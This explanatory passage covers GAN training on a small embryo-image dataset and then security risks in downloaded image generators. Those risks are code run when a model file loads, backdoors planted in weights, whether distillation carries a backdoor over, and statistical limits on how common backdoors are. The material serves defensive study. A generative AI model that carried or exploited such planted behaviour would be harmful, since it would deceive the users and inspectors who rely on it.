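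Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Scarcity*, had only about 3,600 images of human embryos. They used R3GAN, the simplified design from Huang and colleagues, and began with settings similar to those for a large face dataset. The FID stayed around 259. They then changed the schedule of the gradient penalties, whose weight is γ:

| Training | Best FID |
|---|---|
| γ falls quickly from 150 to 15 | about 259 |
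| γ and other settings change much more slowly | 70 |
| γ stays at 75 | 66.7 |
| γ rises from 15 to 150 | 60.0 |
| γ rises from 7 to 75, with stronger augmentation | 57 |
| γ rises from 5 to 40, with longer training | 36 |

Pan and colleagues explain that the discriminator memorises a small dataset early in training, so weakening the penalty soon afterwards lets it overpower the generator. Increasing γ during training gives the strongest protection near the end, when overfitting is worst. However, the improvement from 60 to 36 can't be credited to γ alone, because the last two runs also used more augmentation and trained longer.

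Pan and colleagues wanted to recognise embryos with three cells, a brief stage with few examples. After they balanced the dataset with generated images, the share of these embryos that a classifier found rose from 6% to 69%. This doesn't prove that the generated images are varied, because adding close copies of rare images can also make a classifier detect their class more often. Copying would also make membership attacks easier.

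### Planted behaviour outside the laboratory

A downloaded generator could contain malicious code in its file or malicious behaviour in its weights. Some model formats can run code when a computer loads the file, so an attacker can use them to steal passwords without changing the generated images. A security scanner can look for such code, and a format that stores only numbers excludes it.

Neither measure detects a backdoor like the ones Rawat and colleagues planted, because the backdoor consists of ordinary-looking numbers. Reports of malicious uploads to a public model collection therefore aren't evidence of backdoored generators unless someone has tested how the models behave.

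Distillation might pass a backdoor from the original diffusion model to the student. Rawat and colleagues removed planted behaviour by training new generators to copy only the ordinary output, but a modern student usually starts with the pretrained model's weights. In the adversarial stage on images, Lin and colleagues updated those weights only 350 times. It is an open question whether a backdoor would survive such training, but a laboratory could test this directly.

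The developers' papers on these products are about speed, quality and stable training. They are not security audits, so they provide no evidence either way about planted behaviour.

The absence of a known incident would be stronger evidence that backdoors are rare if many people had inspected generators with a method that works. Suppose inspectors searched 200 randomly chosen generators with a method that finds 82% of backdoors, the rate Rawat and colleagues achieved when they already had the target image. If they found none, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 2% of such generators have a backdoor. If the method found only 10% of backdoors, because nobody knew what to look for, the limit would rise to about 15%. If the inspectors had only looked at random samples of the generators' output, they could have found nothing even if almost any number of the generators had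 backdoors.
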